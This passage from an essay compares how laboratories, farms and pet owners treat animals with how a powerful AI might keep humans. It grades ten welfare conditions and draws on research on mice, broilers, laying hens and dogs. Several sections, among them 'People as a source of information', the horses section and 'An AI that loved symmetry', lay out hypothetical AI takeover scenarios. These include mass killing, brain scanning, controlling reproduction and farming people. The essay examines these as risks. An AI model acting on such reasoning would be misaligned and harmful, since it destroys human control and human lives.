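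Many of the original studies were poorly reported. Only about a third stated that the people measuring the results did not know which cage an animal had come from. Many treated each mouse as a separate piece of evidence, although mice in one cage share the same conditions. Some small studies with unwelcome results also appear to have gone unpublished. The effects remained substantial when Cait and colleagues removed nine small studies with extreme results from their later analyses of disease and reran the calculations without giving more weight to studies with greater reported precision.

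It is less clear why the better cages helped. Cait and colleagues blame stress, but in 78 of the 160 disease studies they could sort by equipment, the only addition was a running wheel, and exercise might protect the heart without making a mouse happier. They couldn't tell which additions mattered most. Still, their evidence fits the choices mice make. Mice will cross an electrified grid to reach a wheel, and may push a weight heavier than themselves to get into an enriched cage.

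Laboratories keep using bare cages, even if these harm both mice and data, partly because providing and cleaning bedding and toys costs money in staff time. Another reason is the belief that bare, identical cages produce more reliable results. *Bored at home*, a review of enrichment research, traces husbandry guidelines mainly to the aims of standardising experiments and meeting basic needs such as food and water.

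In 2000 the animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel named this belief the "standardization fallacy", arguing that strict uniformity can make a result more precise but less general. If a laboratory keeps all its mice at the same age, temperature and noise level, the mice will vary less, so a small effect of a drug will be easier to detect. But the researchers will have learned only what the drug does under those conditions. Another laboratory, with a different building and staff, may find something else even if both did their work well.

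*Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* describes an experiment by John Crabbe and colleagues that shows how hard it is to make conditions uniform across laboratories. They tested several strains of mice in three laboratories that had agreed on the same care and procedures. Six of the eight results still depended on the laboratory, and in five, even the differences between strains changed from one laboratory to another. One remedy is to vary conditions on purpose, much as a medical trial recruits patients at several hospitals.

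Cait and colleagues also checked whether enriched cages made results more variable and found no significant difference, which removes much of the scientific case for bare cages. Since 2010, European law has required nesting material or shelter for laboratory rodents, but as of 2022 United States law did not. A laboratory with money and goodwill could provide much better housing and might learn more by doing so. Bare housing therefore comes from thrift, habit and a mistaken theory of what makes good data, and the pursuit of knowledge doesn't reliably require it.

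### What the three Rs leave out

Most laboratories now say they follow principles that the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959. Replacement means using a method without live animals where one would work. Reduction means using only as many animals as needed to answer the research question. Refinement means causing each animal less suffering, through pain relief, better housing or gentler handling. EU law requires laboratories to apply these "3Rs", and officials may approve a project only if they expect its benefits to outweigh the harm to the animals.

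The principles can conflict. Using the same monkey in several experiments reduces the number of monkeys used, but each one goes through more. Some harmful genes make a mouse ill only if it inherits two copies, so breeders may use parents that carry one. This spares the parents the illness but produces more pups without the genes the researchers need, and staff kill those pups.

Researchers who apply the 3Rs take the purpose of the research as given and look for ways to achieve it with less harm. A laboratory could follow the 3Rs fully and still breed a mouse to develop tumours, choose its companions, stop it from mating and kill it at twelve weeks. Killing it painlessly would count as good practice, because refinement covers how an animal dies. Refinement can also call for an earlier death, since researchers often kill a sick animal before its disease reaches the worst stage.

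The principles also don't let an animal refuse. Project evaluators can object on its behalf by turning down an application, and inspectors visit laboratories. How much these checks achieve depends on how seriously the authorities take them. In 2022, eight of the countries covered by the European Commission's overview carried out no unannounced inspections.

### Plans to replace the animals

The stated final goal of the EU directive is to replace all animals used in research, and several governments have recently set out plans to move towards it. In 2022, the US Congress ended the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, announced in April 2025 that it wanted animal studies to become the exception in preclinical safety testing within three to five years. It began with antibody drugs, for which results in monkeys are often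 a poor guide to results in people. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said in 2025 that it would stop issuing funding calls that only animal studies could meet. Progress will be hard to measure because the main American animal welfare law excludes mice and rats bred for research, and nobody has to count them.

Britain published its strategy in November 2025, with deadlines for particular tests, and the Home Office figures show how some of them stand:

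- Laboratories were to stop using rabbits to check medicines for fever-causing contamination by the end of 2025, and reported no such tests that year.
- For skin and eye irritation, the deadline is the end of 2026. In 2025 no laboratory used animals to meet British rules on either.
- The deadline for skin allergy tests is also the end of 2026. Laboratories carried out 31 such procedures on mice in 2025, all to meet EU requirements or British ones derived from them.

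These are small categories. Tests required by regulators made up 19% of British experiments in 2025, while 54% were basic research, which has no fixed list of tests to replace. Total experiments fell 8% that year, but experiments on dogs rose 9% and those on primates rose 15%.

A working alternative does not always end a practice either. Laboratories can produce certain antibodies by growing cells in a dish or by injecting the cells into a mouse's abdomen and draining the fluid that collects there. British laboratories reported no use of the mouse method in 2025. Laboratories in the EU, almost all of them in France, used it nearly 36,000 times in 2023 and classed 95% of those uses as severe.

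Replacement benefits animals only in that fewer are bred for research. A laboratory that switches from mice to cell cultures orders fewer mice, but it doesn't give the mice it already has larger cages or release them. Some research chimpanzees have gone to sanctuaries, but nobody has proposed that for millions of mice. People who think a laboratory mouse's life is bad on balance can welcome the reduction, since no mouse loses anything by not being conceived. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a population that already existed and wanted to continue.

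### The ten conditions in the laboratory

These grades apply to a typical experiment on mice. Some studies would get different grades, such as ageing research that needs animals to live out their lives.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and shelter | Needed | A starved or chilled mouse gives misleading results, unless hunger or cold is the subject |
| Health care and pain relief | Needed, but sacrificed where illness or pain is the subject | Researchers prevent unplanned disease and cause the disease they want to study |
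| Freedom from fear | Tolerated | Gentle handling helps most studies, but many go ahead without it |
| Normal behaviour | Tolerated | Nests and wheels do the data no harm, but take money and work |
| Chosen company | Sacrificed | Comparable groups require the researcher to assign cage-mates |
| Movement | Sacrificed | A mouse that leaves takes its data with it |
| Reproduction | Sacrificed | Unplanned litters would spoil the strain and the experiment |
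| An unaltered body and lineage | Sacrificed | Inbred and engineered mice are easier to compare, or have the disease under study |
| A full lifespan | Sacrificed | The study ends, and researchers need the organs |
| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Tolerated | Evaluators and inspectors exist because the public demands them |

The five conditions graded simply as sacrificed pass the test for a reliable sacrifice. Even a rich laboratory whose staff were fond of their mice would control their breeding and kill most of them young, because the research depends on both. Deliberate illness also passes the test in studies that require it.

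Medical research on people supports the last grade. A mouse that could refuse an injection would disrupt any study, but researchers learn a good deal from people who are free to refuse. Volunteers in a drug trial can leave whenever they like, and researchers plan for some to do so. Researchers accept this because law and professional ethics require it, and they accepted much less before those rules existed.

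### People as a source of information

An AI might keep humans for the same reason. It could want to know how its makers thought, or how intelligent life tends to develop. If it expected to meet aliens one day, it could study humans, one of its few examples of a species that had built machines like itself, to guess what the aliens might be like. An AI could have this motive even if it felt no affection for humans and had very different goals from ours. Killing everyone is also irreversible, so an AI unsure what it might later want to know would have some reason to wait.

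The motive is weak in other ways. An AI might need to study only a few thousand people, and each further year of watching them would probably teach it less than the one before. It could also learn about the origins of intelligence from other animals, other AIs or creatures it designed. Knowledge would be a reason to keep humans only if studying them taught the AI more than anything else it could do with the same effort.

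Above all, an AI might not need living people. When laboratories have no current use for a strain of mice, they can freeze its embryos or sperm and stop keeping the animals. They can recreate the strain if a question comes up later, without having to feed any mice in the meantime.

The human version appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario of how competition between AI companies might end. In its darker ending, an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, and robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for future study or revival. The brain scanning is one detail in a story, with no separate argument for it, and nobody can yet scan a human brain well enough to copy a mind. But it shows how an AI could be curious about humans and still leave none alive.

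The AI might also use a stored scan to answer new questions, which it couldn't do with an ordinary record. If it could run the scan as a working mind, it could put the same person through an experiment a thousand times, each time from the same starting point, so its subjects would be more uniform than any inbred strain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would feel anything. If it would, most of the ten conditions would matter to it as much as to a person with a body, and the AI could deny it all of them without spoiling the data.

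Living people would have a better chance if the AI wanted to know how humans behave when left to themselves. It would then act more like a biologist watching wild chimpanzees than a laboratory scientist, and several grades would change. It would need to let people choose their own companions, move about, have children and keep their ordinary bodies, because interfering with any of this would spoil its observations. But people might not get medicine or protection, because an AI studying how human societies develop would have a reason not to cure diseases or stop wars.

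## Animals kept for what they produce: the farm

A farmer keeps animals for their meat, eggs, milk, wool or work, and usually competes with other farmers to sell the product. The farmer's profit depends on how much each animal yields and how much it costs to keep. A farmer can raise that profit by changing the animal's surroundings, for example by fitting more hens into a shed. Breeders can also change the animal itself so that it produces more from the same feed and space.

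Scientists do both to mice, but they need only a certain number for each experiment, whereas a farmer can nearly always sell more. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers and slaughterhouses killed roughly 75 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle a year in the early 2020s. That is about nine chickens for every person alive. Breeders have also changed chickens faster than any other farm animal, so chickens show most clearly how the motive to sell more affects animals.

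### How breeders changed the meat chicken

Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), at the University of Alberta, raised three kinds of meat chicken side by side with the same feed and housing. Two were lines that researchers had kept since 1957 and 1978 without selecting the birds for growth, so they still grew much as commercial chickens did in those years. The third was a commercial breed from 2005. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

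Since the birds lived in the same conditions, the gap must come from their genes. The modern birds also needed less feed to grow meat. From the fourth week to the eighth, a 1957 bird ate about 28 grams of feed for each gram of breast meat it had grown, and a 2005 bird ate about 9 grams. Zuidhof attributes the speed of the change to how many offspring chickens have. A hen can have about 120 a year and a cockerel close to 1,000, so breeders can pick a few outstanding birds from many. A cow may have one calf a year, and cattle have changed much less.

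Chickens took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take about 5 or 6, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Their leg strength has not always kept pace with this growth. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, scored the walking of 51,000 British broilers (meat chickens) from 176 flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. Granquist, Vasdal and colleagues (2019), in *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens*, found that about 19% of Norwegian broilers scored in the same poor range, but those birds were lighter, at 29 days old. We therefore can't tell from the two surveys whether legs improved in between.

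*Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that some lame birds die of thirst beside the feeder, much like the chicken in the Farm Animal Welfare Council's example. Many birds also spend most of the day lying on damp litter, which burns the skin of their breasts and legs.

*Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) attributes leg problems to infection, poor nutrition and lack of exercise as well as fast growth. In its account, the large breast shifts the bird's weight forward over short legs, which makes walking harder, and the bones then develop less well because the bird walks less. A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or that farmers culled,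 with no significant difference between types of production. This is some evidence against blaming the breed, although data on dead birds are a poor measure of how well the survivors walked.

The heart can also fail to keep up with a broiler's growth. A larger body needs more oxygen, so the heart pumps more blood, but the vessels in the lungs can carry only so much. According to Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, pressure then rises in the lungs, the right side of the heart strains, and in the worst cases fluid collects in the belly. In one experiment they report, the heart's main pumping chamber narrowed by about 22% at each beat in birds with this condition, compared with 39% in unaffected broilers. They caution that fast growth doesn't make heart failure inevitable.

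### Why the parents go hungry

Meat chickens die so young that many of these problems have little time to develop. Their parents, which have much the same genes for appetite and growth, have to stay alive and fertile for 60 to 70 weeks, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies*. If the parents ate freely, they would become obese, develop heart and leg trouble, and produce fewer chicks.

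Farmers therefore limit how much the birds eat. *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* (Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2014) puts the usual ration at about a third of what they would eat if given the choice. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* gives 20% to 25% while the birds are growing up, when the restriction is harshest. Some farms feed them only every other day.

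Dixon and colleagues wanted to know how hungry such birds are without offering them food, since seeing food might make them hungrier. They gave 20 young hens the commercial ration, 20 twice as much and 20 three times as much. Each hen could then walk through water, which hens dislike, to a platform covered in wood shavings. The platform never held food, but a hen could scratch and peck there as if searching for it. Over eight tests the researchers lengthened the stretch of water from half a metre to four metres and deepened it until it wet the hens' bodies.

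The hens on the commercial ration crossed in more tests, arrived sooner and spent longer searching. They kept putting up with the crossing to look for food in a place where they had never found any. In their pens, they finished the day's ration within 15 minutes.

Nielsen and colleagues allow that some farmers also ration the birds to save feed. But even a rich and kind farmer with this breed would have to choose between hungry birds and sick ones. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* concludes that slower-growing breeds need less rationing and may need none. However, *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a slower bird, taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, would need 27% more feed energy in total than today's fast-growing one.

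The parents suffer from another side effect of selection. Breeders chose males that mate often, and some now mate so often that they tear the hens' feathers and skin. Many farms respond by cutting off parts of the males' toes. They also trim birds' beaks to limit wounds from pecking, which hunger can make worse. Nielsen and colleagues recommend ending such cutting and managing the birds better instead.

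### Laying hens and their brothers

Hens are another example of what happens when farmers change an animal's surroundings. Until the EU's ban on barren cages took effect in 2012, each caged hen had at least 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. EUbusiness' *Welfare of Laying Hens Directive* lists 750 square centimetres per hen for an "enriched" cage, which also has a nest and a perch. For hens kept without cages, EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lists a limit of nine per square metre of usable area, or about 1,110 square centimetres each.

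More space lets a hen do more, but it hasn't protected her bones. In *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens*, Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen (2021) examined nearly 4,800 birds from 40 flocks at the end of their laying lives, looking for breaks in the keel, the ridge of the breastbone that anchors the flight muscles.

| Housing | Legal minimum space per hen | Hens with a broken keel | Hens with four or more breaks |
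| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm² | 86% | 20% |
| Barn or aviary | about 1,110 cm² | 95% | 49% |
| Organic or free range | at least about 1,110 cm² indoors, plus a run | 94% | 43% |

The percentages for broken keels are averages that allow for the large variation between flocks. The differences between them could be due to chance, but the number of breaks per hen did differ between systems. Earlier research had found a larger advantage for cages. A British field study described in *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* found broken keels in 36% of hens in furnished cages and 86% in a free-range system with high perches. Thøfner and colleagues suspect that researchers who only felt the keel by hand missed many breaks in caged hens, because those breaks often heal with almost no lump.

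Nobody is sure why so many keels break. People usually blame collisions with perches, but those don't easily explain the breaks in caged hens. The tip of the keel is still turning from cartilage to bone when hens begin to lay, so the demands of egg production may weaken it. In the Danish flocks, the risk fell by about 12% for each week later that hens began laying, and none of the 38 cockerels had a break. *A Descriptive Study of Keel Bone Fractures in Hens and Roosters* also cites a small study that found far fewer breaks in red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of domestic hens. If egg production is to blame, better housing alone can't solve the problem, because the way hens have been bred is part of the cause.

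Most male chicks of laying breeds live for less than a day, because they can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be raised profitably for meat. Hatcheries sort the chicks by sex and kill the males with gas or in a high-speed grinder. Common estimates put the number killed at about seven billion a year worldwide. Like surplus laboratory mice, these chicks are usually healthy but lack the trait their keeper wanted.

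Germany and France have restricted the killing of male chicks, and some hatcheries there now detect the sex of embryos and discard the eggs with males. Another solution is to raise the males of a breed kept for both eggs and meat. Nielsen and colleagues report that males of one such breed weigh 1.92 kilograms after 63 days, while a fast-growing meat chicken reaches 2 to 2.5 kilograms in about 37. The farmer has to feed the slower bird for almost another month and gets less breast meat.

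### Pigs, cattle and the age of slaughter

On many farms, a pregnant sow lives in a crate about two metres long and 60 centimetres wide. She can stand up and lie down but can't turn around, although Brambell's committee had called turning around a basic need in 1965. Crates save space, stop sows fighting and let a worker feed each one separately. Many farms use another crate around the birth, partly to stop the sow crushing her piglets when she lies down. Confining her then benefits the piglets as well as the farmer. Pens where sows can turn around also work, but they take more room and more skill.

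Farmers castrate male piglets, usually in their first week and often without pain relief, because meat from some adult males smells unpleasant when cooked. British farmers mostly leave their pigs intact and slaughter them before the smell becomes a serious problem. A vaccine can also suppress the smell, although it still stops the pig's sexual development for the sake of the meat. Farmers could therefore avoid causing the pain of castration, and often they could avoid the operation altogether.

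Cattle breeding leaves the animals even less choice. On most large dairy farms, a worker inseminates the cow with semen from a bull she never meets. The farmer chooses the bull largely for the milk his daughters are likely to give, and one popular bull can father many thousands of calves. A cow gives milk because she has had a calf, and most dairy farmers take the calf away within a day or so. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book, that even farmers who are closer to their cattle don't let them mate as they like, because the pairing affects the farm's future profits.

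Most farm animals die long before old age would kill them. The lifespans here are approximate and assume good care.

| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Possible lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meat chicken | 4 to 6 weeks | 5 to 8 years |
| Laying hen | about 18 months | 5 to 8 years |
| Pig raised for meat | about 6 months | 15 years |
| Beef cattle | 1.5 to 2 years | 20 years |
| Dairy cow | 5 to 6 years | 20 years |

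Farmers time a chicken's slaughter by how efficiently it turns feed into meat. The modern birds in Zuidhof's study gained weight fastest at around six weeks. After that, a chicken adds less meat for what it eats, and a younger bird would make better use of the space. Laying hens and dairy cows live longer because they produce eggs or milk every day, and farmers replace them when production drops or they fall ill.

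### Which losses the motive requires

Some of these losses come from scarcity. EU law limits meat chickens to between 33 and 42 kilograms per square metre, depending on conditions in the shed. Nielsen and colleagues recommend 11 kilograms, or about five birds close to slaughter weight. If only one farmer followed that advice, they would have to charge more than their neighbours and might go out of business. If shoppers paid the difference, or the law required it of every farm, the farmer could provide the space and still sell chickens. The same applies to pain relief, dry litter and perches.

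Other losses began in ignorance. Breeders in the 1950s selected for what they could easily measure, such as weight and feed, and did not intend to produce lame birds. Once breeders know how to score leg strength, they can select for it, but scientists are still looking for the cause of keel fractures.

Wealth and knowledge would not prevent the remaining losses. A rich farmer who loved her cows and understood them perfectly would still choose which bulls to breed them with if she wanted as much milk as possible. The grades below are for farm animals in general and assume a keeper who wants output.

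| Condition | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and shelter | Needed, except for the parents of fast-growing meat chickens | Growth, eggs and milk all depend on feed |
| Health care and pain relief | Needed where illness cuts output, otherwise tolerated | Painful conditions that don't affect the yield give the farmer little reason to act |
| Freedom from fear | Tolerated | Calm animals often yield more, but rough handling saves time |
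| Normal behaviour | Tolerated | Litter, perches and pasture are compatible with production |
| Chosen company | Tolerated, except between males and females | Animals can pick companions within a herd, but farmers decide who mates |
| Movement | Sacrificed | Farmers can provide room, but an animal free to leave might never yield anything |
| Reproduction | Sacrificed | The choice of parents determines what the next generation yields |
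| An unaltered body and lineage | Sacrificed | Breeding is one of the main ways to raise output |
| A full lifespan | Sacrificed for meat, tolerated for eggs, milk and work | Only meat requires the animal's death |
| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Tolerated | Inspectors and protesters act for the animals because other people care |

The grade for lifespan matters for the comparison with AI. A kind and wealthy egg farmer could let old hens retire, as some people with a few garden hens do, because a retired hen takes feed but doesn't stop the others laying. An AI that wanted labour, ideas or conversation from people would be more like an egg farmer than a butcher. It could let people grow old, but wanting their work would give it no reason to.

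A keeper's wealth doesn't help the animals much either if the keeper wants as much output as possible. A farmer who comes into money but cares only about the number of eggs will buy more hens, because larger perches for the existing hens add few eggs. Similarly, an AI with an unlimited appetite for whatever humans made might own a galaxy and still house people tightly, since any space it saved could hold more of them. An AI that wanted only a fixed amount could be generous once it had enough.

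### What happened to the horses

Working animals can also be replaced by something that does their job better, as horses were when motor vehicles arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many unwanted horses to slaughter, some for pet food.

The number of horses later rose again, to about seven million in recent years. Most are kept for riding, sport and company. Their owners would gain nothing by replacing them with a more efficient machine, because much of what they pay for is being with a horse.

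In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers readers who ask why an AI indifferent to humans wouldn't leave them alone, and he extends the example of the horse to cattle. To the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows, he replies that people can't yet rearrange the matter in a cow into something they would find more useful. If laboratory-grown meat succeeds, he expects that the cow population might also collapse. Such meat has so far made no visible difference to the number of cattle, so this remains a prediction, while the fall in horse numbers has already happened.

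Owners could reduce the number of horses without killing them all, because they already controlled breeding. An AI that controlled human reproduction could likewise let a population of workers dwindle once it had no use for them, even if each person lived to old age.

### An AI that loved symmetry

An AI might keep people for something less practical than labour. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that an AI with a taste for simple explanations would come to love humans, because humans are good at finding them. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard the same argument about AIs that value art, truth or curiosity. They reply with a deliberately dull example, an AI that values symmetry, because nobody is tempted to think that valuing symmetry would make an AI kind.

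Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans kept by an AI for their symmetry would probably end up in farms. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as wheels, but an AI could turn the matter in their bodies and cities into far more symmetrical objects. Even if its taste were so odd that it wanted only humans, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical possible, so it would clone the best of them or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them run around, because it could keep more of them by using less space and fewer resources for each.

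The example of the chicken supports the later steps of the argument well. People wanted eggs and meat, so they bred new kinds of chicken and kept them in small spaces. Campaigners and shoppers have improved the lives of some hens, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these people also care about the hens, and that wanting eggs alone would never have led them to protest. By the same reasoning, an AI would treat humans well only if it cared about humans themselves.

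The evidence for the first step is weaker, because that step depends on what an AI could build. People abandon a living producer when they have a better machine, as they did with horses, and a very capable AI should find better machines for most purposes. But the argument also assumes that the AI wants as much symmetry as it can get. A person who likes symmetry may hang one patterned rug on the wall and think no more about it. An AI with similar tastes might have little reason to redesign anyone, though it would also have little reason to protect them.

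In the discussion below his article, Soares says he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as sparing us if it replaces us with an "optimized" copy. The modern meat chicken illustrates this worry. There are far more chickens than there ever were junglefowl, but few of them could live as junglefowl do.

### Healthy and willing partners

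One could object that some producers do best with healthy, willing partners. A chicken that dies early brings in no money, and a lame one may eat and grow less. Lisiecka and colleagues cite 25 years of breeding records in which companies substantially improved their birds' legs, although heavier birds tend to inherit slightly worse legs. Kościów and colleagues report a similar result for a disease that hardens the breast muscle. After about two more years of selection, the disease was 18% less common in relative terms, while the yield of breast meat had risen by about 1%.

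So health and output can improve together. But output can also stay high while health declines, and then the farmer has little reason to pay for health. Most keel fractures appear between the 25th and 54th week of a hen's life, yet the Danish flocks for which Thøfner and colleagues had records were still laying about 95 eggs a day per 100 hens in week 50. Scientists think the fractures are painful, but a farmer looking only at the egg count might never notice them.

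Farm animals' willingness to cooperate has similar limits. On farms with milking robots, cows choose when to be milked. They walk into the machine mainly because it gives them food they like, and the farmer saves work. But the farmer still picks the father of each cow's calf, takes the calf away, and sends the cow to slaughter when she gives too little milk.

People might have more bargaining power than cows, since much of what they do is hard to force. An unhappy engineer can keep ideas to herself without a guard knowing, whereas a guard can count the bricks a prisoner lays. An AI that needed human inventions might therefore have good reason to offer inventors comfort, company and a say in their work. This is the most hopeful version of being kept for what we produce, but it would last only until the AI could get equally good inventions from a machine, or from people it had bred to be eager.

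Economists would add that, by the principle of comparative advantage, even a weak producer can be worth trading with, because it frees a stronger one to do what it does best. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker producer will earn enough to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage low enough to keep every horse in work, but eventually that wage no longer paid for the horse's feed. Soares expects the AI to go further and take people apart once it can turn their matter into a better trading partner.

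One commenter on his article objected that humans might still have some value for trade and science, and that even a little value would be enough because sparing them would take such a tiny share of an AI's resources. But it would be enough only if people yielded more than the AI could get by using those resources in some other way. For example, someone who wants only transport and already owns a lorry won't keep a horse, however little it eats.

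## Animals kept for affection: pets

People keep pets mainly for company, and most owners love their pets. *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?*, a review of research on neutering, cites a 2023 survey in which 97% of American pet owners called their pets part of the family. Scientists kill healthy mice because experiments require it, and farmers crowd hens because space costs money. Most pet owners have neither reason to harm their animals, and many would spend heavily to save a sick one.

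Pets are the strongest test of whether people would be safe with an AI that was fond of them. If prosperous owners deny something to animals they love, such an AI might deny it to humans too. Most of the evidence is about dogs, the pets researchers have studied most closely.

### Why owners neuter the dogs they love

A vet neuters an animal by removing its testes or ovaries. This ends the animal's fertility. It also changes how the animal grows and behaves, because these organs make most of the body's sex hormones. American owners rarely had their pets neutered until the early 1970s. According to *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water*, the number of strays then attracted public attention, and the first subsidised neutering clinic opened in 1971. Many vets and welfare groups in English-speaking countries now regard neutering as part of being a responsible owner.

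*Desexing Dogs*, a research review, reports that owners have neutered 64% of dogs in the United States, 54% in the United Kingdom, 47% in Ireland and fewer than 10% in Sweden. These figures come from separate surveys, some of them small. The British survey covered only 431 owners, according to *Neutering of cats and dogs in Ireland*. The same paper gives a rate of 82% for American cats.

Owners and vets give three main reasons for neutering pets. A female dog can have several puppies in a litter, and there may not be homes for them. Unneutered males are more likely to roam and fight, and females in heat attract males from around the neighbourhood. Neutering also has health benefits for females, because removing the ovaries makes an infected womb very unlikely, and doing it early makes breast cancer rarer.

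A vet can sterilize a dog without affecting its hormones by cutting or blocking the tubes that carry sperm or eggs. *Effects of castration and sterilization on baseline and response levels of cortisol* notes that keepers of pets, farm animals and zoo animals mostly choose to remove the testicles or ovaries instead. Habit and medical benefits explain some of this preference, but many owners also want a calmer animal and expect the operation to produce one.

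People's affection for their dogs doesn't determine whether they neuter them. *Regulating Companion Dog Welfare* (Andersen, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) compared the dog laws of eleven Western countries and states, and all but Norway allowed owners to neuter a dog without a medical reason. Andersen and colleagues examined the legislation itself and found that Germany and Sweden both permit such neutering, although *Desexing Dogs* describes it as illegal in Germany and *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering* describes it as illegal in Sweden. Swedish owners therefore seem to leave their dogs intact mostly by custom.

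Norwegians and Swedes presumably love their dogs as much as Americans do, but many Norwegians consider neutering needless mutilation, whereas Americans consider it a responsible precaution. Loving owners can forgo the surgery, but very few give up control over their dogs' reproduction. Norwegian owners keep their dogs on a lead or behind a fence, and separate them from other dogs when a female is in heat. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and several countries regulate how many litters a female may have. England allows six in her lifetime, and Italy allows seven.

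Having plenty of money wouldn't much change how many pets people keep. An owner who could afford forty dogs might still want only two, because each one needs attention as well as food.

### Do neutered dogs live longer?

Owners who neuter a dog for its own good can cite evidence that neutered dogs live longer. Hoffman, Creevy and Promislow (2013), in *Reproductive Capability Is Associated with Lifespan and Cause of Death*, examined the records of 70,574 dogs that died at North American veterinary teaching hospitals between 1984 and 2004. The neutered dogs died at 9.4 years on average and the intact ones at 7.9. Neutering was associated with a life expectancy 26% longer in females and 14% longer in males.

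After allowing for age, Hoffman and colleagues also found that neutered dogs were less likely than intact dogs to have died of infection or injury, and more likely to have died of cancer or autoimmune disease. The odds that cancer was the cause of death were about 50% higher for a neutered dog than for an intact dog of the same age and sex.

The longer average lifespan of neutered dogs may overstate the benefit of neutering. A dog has to survive until its operation to count as neutered, so every puppy that dies young and unneutered lowers the average for intact dogs. Hoffman and colleagues left out dogs under a year old, which removes part of this bias, but they didn't know when each dog had its operation. Owners who neuter a dog may also take better care of it in other ways. Hoffman and colleagues thought money was unlikely to explain their result, since all the owners could afford a specialist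 hospital, but owners with money can still fail to keep a dog away from traffic.

Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022), in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, found a similar gap among 30,563 British dogs. Life expectancy was 12.0 years for neutered females and 10.5 for intact females, compared with 11.5 for neutered males and 10.6 for intact males. Teng and colleagues urge great caution with these numbers for the same reasons.

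Neutering might still lengthen life. Sex hormones can weaken the immune system, and a dog that doesn't roam is less likely to be hit by a car or catch an infection from another dog. Hoffman and colleagues also mention two studies in which castrated men outlived other men, one of them about Korean eunuchs. A keeper that wanted people to live as long as possible, and gave no weight to what they wanted, could take such findings as a reason to castrate them.

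Neutering can also harm a dog's joints, depending on its breed and age at the operation. In *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs*, Hart, Hart and colleagues (2020) used about 15 years of records from the veterinary hospital of the University of California, Davis, to count dogs with at least one of three disorders: malformed hips, malformed elbows, or a torn knee ligament. Two popular large breeds did badly on this measure.

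| Dogs | Joint disorder if left intact | If neutered before 6 months | If neutered at 6 to 11 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Retriever, male | 5% | 25% | 11% |
| Golden Retriever, female | 4% | 18% | 11% |
| German Shepherd, male | 6% | 19% | 18% |
| German Shepherd, female | 5% | 20% | 15% |

Sex hormones help stop bone growth, so a dog neutered early grows taller, which may strain its joints. Small breeds such as the Chihuahua showed no increase in joint problems, and neither did the Great Dane, one of the largest breeds.

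Most breeds also showed no clear rise after neutering in the four cancers that Hart and colleagues tracked. Among female Golden Retrievers, however, 5% of intact dogs had one of these cancers, compared with 11% to 17% of neutered dogs, depending on their age at neutering. Among male Boxers, the rate was 17% in intact dogs and 32% in those neutered before the age of two.

Some of the groups were tiny, and the average dog's record ended when it was about five, too early to catch many cancers of old age. The results on joint disorders in the common large breeds are more reliable. When Hart and colleagues looked only at dogs they could follow to age eight or later, the gap remained.

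They mostly advise owners to wait to neuter, for example until a German Shepherd is over two, but for most small breeds they leave the age to the owner. Owners who love their dogs have good reason to follow this advice, so the joint damage probably comes from ignorance and should become rarer as the findings spread. But better evidence about timing won't lead many owners to let their dogs breed freely.

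### Faces that people love

Owners and breeders have also changed dogs' bodies. Bulldogs, French Bulldogs and Pugs have very short skulls, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it can block the airway. Many of these dogs snore, struggle in warm weather or faint after exercise. They are also prone to spinal disease and difficult births, and vets deliver most bulldog litters by caesarean section.

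Many people find flat-faced dogs appealing because a flat face with large, forward-facing eyes looks something like a baby's. The same flat face gives the dogs trouble breathing, though breeders didn't set out to make them ill.

Teng and colleagues found that several flat-faced breeds had the shortest lives of the 18 breeds they studied. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of British records, of 584,734 dogs, and found smaller gaps in lifespan.

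| Dogs | Average lifespan in years (Teng) | Age by which half have died (McMillan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French Bulldog | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Bulldog | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Pug | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| Labrador Retriever | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Border Collie | 12.1 | 13.1 |
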